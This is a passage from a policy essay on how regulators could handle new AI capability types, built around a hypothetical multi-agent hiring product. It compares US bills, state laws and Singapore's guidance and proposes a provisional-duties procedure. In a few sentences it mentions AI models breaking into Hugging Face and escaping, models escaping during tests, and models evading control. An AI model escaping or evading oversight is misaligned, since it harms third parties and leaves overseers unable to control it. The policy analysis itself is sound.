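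Rules for companies above a spending limit work as long as new types of capability first appear at large companies. Reasoning models and computer-using agents did, but a small company can build a scaffold. Tessel would fall far below any sensible spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim their approach should be the only one. Goemans and colleagues likewise list rules for companies as one layer among several, alongside rules for systems, agents and cloud services. A cloud rule could reach Tessel if it rents its computers, but not if it or its customers run the downloadable model on their own machines.

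### Frequent guidance and scheduled review

Singapore relies on guidance it can revise without a vote. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, after general frameworks in 2019 and 2020 and one for generative AI in 2024. The agentic framework tells organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make named people accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The authority calls it a living document and invites companies to submit case studies.

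Much of the advice concerns access, so some of it would apply to Tessel's agent without revision. An organisation that followed it would limit the tools and outside services its agent could use and choose points at which a person must approve an action. Hiring unknown agents would be hard to reconcile with those controls. But the framework is voluntary and carries no penalty for companies that ignore it. A court might treat the guidance as evidence of what reasonable care requires, which would give it some indirect force. Guidance seems best suited to the first year or two of a new type, when most companies want to behave well but don't yet know how.

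California's SB 53 sets a fixed timetable instead. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider how simple each definition is, whether companies could tell in advance that it applied to them, and whether outsiders could verify it.

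A scheduled review makes officials look at the rule again without anyone having to persuade them first. But the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature still has to pass them. The criteria also favour compute, which is simple and known early, over measures of what a product does. The list of definitions leaves out "catastrophic risk" and "substantially modified". A new type built on an old model would first cause problems with the second of these terms.

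Drafters can make some parts of a law easier to change than others. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules for frontier AI and finds that they agree on most duties, such as publishing a safety plan and assessing dangerous capabilities, but differ on what to govern. That suggests putting the duties in the statute and letting an agency revise the list of covered products.

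### How three US bills would treat an unforeseen capability

Congress is considering three serious frontier AI bills, none of which has passed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* gives the most detailed answer on when a changed model needs reassessment. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as "adding a new feature", that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. New tools could count even if the model needed no further training. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write the criteria, whereas companies in California choose their own.

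The test is somewhat circular, though, because a developer may not know whether a feature calls for an assessment until it has assessed it. The bill also limits catastrophic risk to a fixed set of cases. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, and the model must have helped with certain weapons, committed a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A capability that allowed 100,000 small frauds would not fit this definition well.

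The July text would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. It also requires the Under Secretary to set each one to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, which may be impossible if the compute needed for a dangerous ability keeps falling. A "large" developer must also exceed both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing wouldn't qualify.

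The bill's best provision for an unforeseen type may be its treatment of outside verifiers, private organisations that the government would license to assess the largest developers. An applicant has to explain how its tests will keep up with the technology, and it loses its licence if technical change makes its methods obsolete. Verifiers would therefore have a financial reason to check whether their tests still work. The Foundation for American Innovation supports this design because it draws on specialists and limits government intervention to imminent catastrophic risk. But a government office would have to notice that a verifier had fallen behind, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill gives that office too little to work with.

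Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The July text would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI, but none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. This matters for new capability types because a state may respond to one before Congress does. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois have already enacted. However, if states remain free to pass their own laws, companies may face several definitions of the same new type.

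Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a covered model couldn't avoid review just because its new capability wasn't on a list. But approval applies at release, and a model can gain abilities afterwards when other companies build on it. Tessel's year-old model, for example, could have been approved long before anyone thought of hiring agents.

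The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used, even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability doesn't depend on a list of capabilities, so it should apply to a new capability type from the first day.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to the Office of Representative Whitesides. But a growth limit needs a measure of growth. A company could stay within a limit on Epoch AI's index while giving its agent access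 to customers' bank accounts. The draft's power to require meaningful human oversight seems more useful against that kind of change.

Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period. The first models evaluators tested under the law could then handle tasks 32 times as long as those the models its drafters knew could handle.

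None of the three would clearly cover Tessel. FRONTIER's developer duties apply to companies that train very large models, and the other two also focus on advanced models and their developers. That focus may be right for laws about catastrophe, but a regulator would need another rule for a new capability type that starts in a scaffold.

### The case against relying on classification

Some critics would put much less effort into deciding what is new. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will probably keep improving fast. They expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly, and think the pace of adaptation will determine when the effects arrive. They recommend reforming institutions, and consider society's resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks.

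If they are right, the date a capability appears matters less than the date hospitals, banks and criminals start using it well, and a regulator who studies every release is watching the wrong event. Resilience also has an advantage over any definition, because a good defence often works even when nobody knows what type of attacker it faces. If banks can trace and reverse suspicious payments, they limit the damage from Tessel's product whether one agent, ten agents or a gang of people committed the fraud.

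*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, also argues that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketing campaign from a scam. The recipient's email provider can see who sent the message and how many others went out, so it is better placed to stop a scam. The same applies to hired agents, each of which lacks information about what the others are doing.

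Classification also leads companies to design products that fall just outside a category, and officials spend time on borderline cases when they could be looking for harm.

The main reply is that a government relying on resilience still has to decide whom to oversee. Banks can prepare for split-up fraud only if somebody tells them it is possible, and a duty to report has to fall on particular companies. Better defences might have stopped the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but only someone with access to OpenAI could find out how they had escaped. Institutional reform leaves the same question open, since a better-staffed agency still has to decide which products to examine first.

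The weight each side deserves depends on whether a harm requires widespread adoption. Job losses require it, so governments will usually have time to watch how employers use a new capability and regulate those uses. A cyberattack may require only one user, or none if the model escapes during a test. Resilience also takes years to build and can't undo deaths from an engineered disease. The case against classification is therefore persuasive for most of the economy and weakest for the sudden harms that the frontier bills address.

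### A procedure with a deadline

The following procedure combines parts of these proposals. It is a synthesis, and no legislature has adopted it in this form.

1. **Watch for signals.** The agency collects incident reports, test results and warnings from outside experts. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track one such signal, how well AI systems develop further AI models.
2. **Triage.** Within two weeks, staff decide whether the product breaks an assumption in an existing rule, using the list of obstacles that Wang and colleagues recommend. If it doesn't, they close the file and publish a short reason.
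3. **Apply provisional duties.** The agency chooses from a short menu that the legislature wrote in advance, such as notifying the agency, keeping records and reporting incidents. A ban isn't on the menu.
4. **Consult.** Companies, users and researchers comment on evidence from the provisional period.
5. **Confirm or lapse.** The agency adopts lasting duties by a fixed date, or the provisional ones end automatically.

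Each step has some precedent. The July FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, and the Commerce Secretary would have to justify each order at a hearing soon afterwards (Office of Representative Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would have required developers above a compute threshold to submit models for government testing. The bill also set a 360-day deadline for recommending permanent rules. Outside AI, the US Controlled Substances Act lets the government restrict a new drug on 30 days' notice while it decides on permanent controls. The restriction lasts two years and can be extended once, by a year.

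The provisional step makes the rest workable. If staff think there is a 20% chance that Tessel's agent is a new type, they should act when missing it would do more than four times as much harm as intervening needlessly. A few months of needless record-keeping does little harm, so it meets that condition much more easily than a ban would.

In Tessel's case, the dates might look like this:

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
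|---|---|
| 1 March | Tessel releases the agent |
| 22 March | A payment company reports a fraud that used agents from 12 providers |
| 5 April | Staff finish triage and find that the rules assume one provider can see the whole job |
| 19 April | Provisional duties begin, with an end date of 19 October |
| 3 May to 2 July | The agency consults |
| 17 September | The agency publishes its decision |
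| 19 October | Lasting duties replace the provisional ones, or nothing does |

The provisional duties apply to any company whose product pays agents outside the company's control for more than 1,000 jobs a month. This wording describes an action that payment records can confirm, so nobody has to agree on what "multi-agent system" means. The duties don't cover a student's experiment. Tessel has to notify the agency, keep each job's full plan for six months, and attach a reference number that every hired agent passes on.

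Suppose the consultation shows that banks used the reference numbers to connect payments from the same fraud, but officials learned nothing from the notifications that they couldn't learn from the app stores. The agency then confirms the reference-number and record-keeping duties and lets the notification duty lapse. Duties apply to Tessel seven weeks after release, and lasting rules follow in under eight months. By comparison, the EU took 32 months after ChatGPT's launch to apply duties to general-purpose models.

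### Where the procedure could fail

The first step is probably the weakest. The payment company noticed the connection in this example, but it might easily have taken the 12 small losses as unrelated. Monitoring aimed at a known concern such as self-improving AI wouldn't have helped. If the new type had appeared in a company that used it only internally, there might have been no outside witness.

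The volume of signals could also overwhelm the agency. If it received 20 signals a month and one in ten passed triage, it would have 12 sets of six-month duties running at any time, each with its own consultation. Overloaded staff would be tempted to reject doubtful cases at triage, which would bring back the error the procedure was meant to prevent.

If duties lapse by default at the deadline, companies gain by withholding evidence until then, but if duties continue by default, the agency never has to decide. A legislature may also keep extending a deadline set in law. The US government placed temporary controls on fentanyl-related substances in 2018, and Congress kept extending them until it made them permanent in 2025. Allowing one extension, with published reasons, would help with ordinary delays but couldn't bind a later legislature.

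Criminals can avoid the duties by running their own copy of the scaffold and leaving out the reference numbers. Providers of the hired agents could refuse jobs that arrive without a number, but this works only if most providers take part, including those in other countries.

Finally, seven weeks, though fast for a government, is too slow to prevent some harms. A society can absorb several weeks of travel fraud. If Tessel's agent had let people assemble a pathogen by ordering each step from a different laboratory's agent, the first sign might have been an outbreak, and any provisional duty would have come too late.
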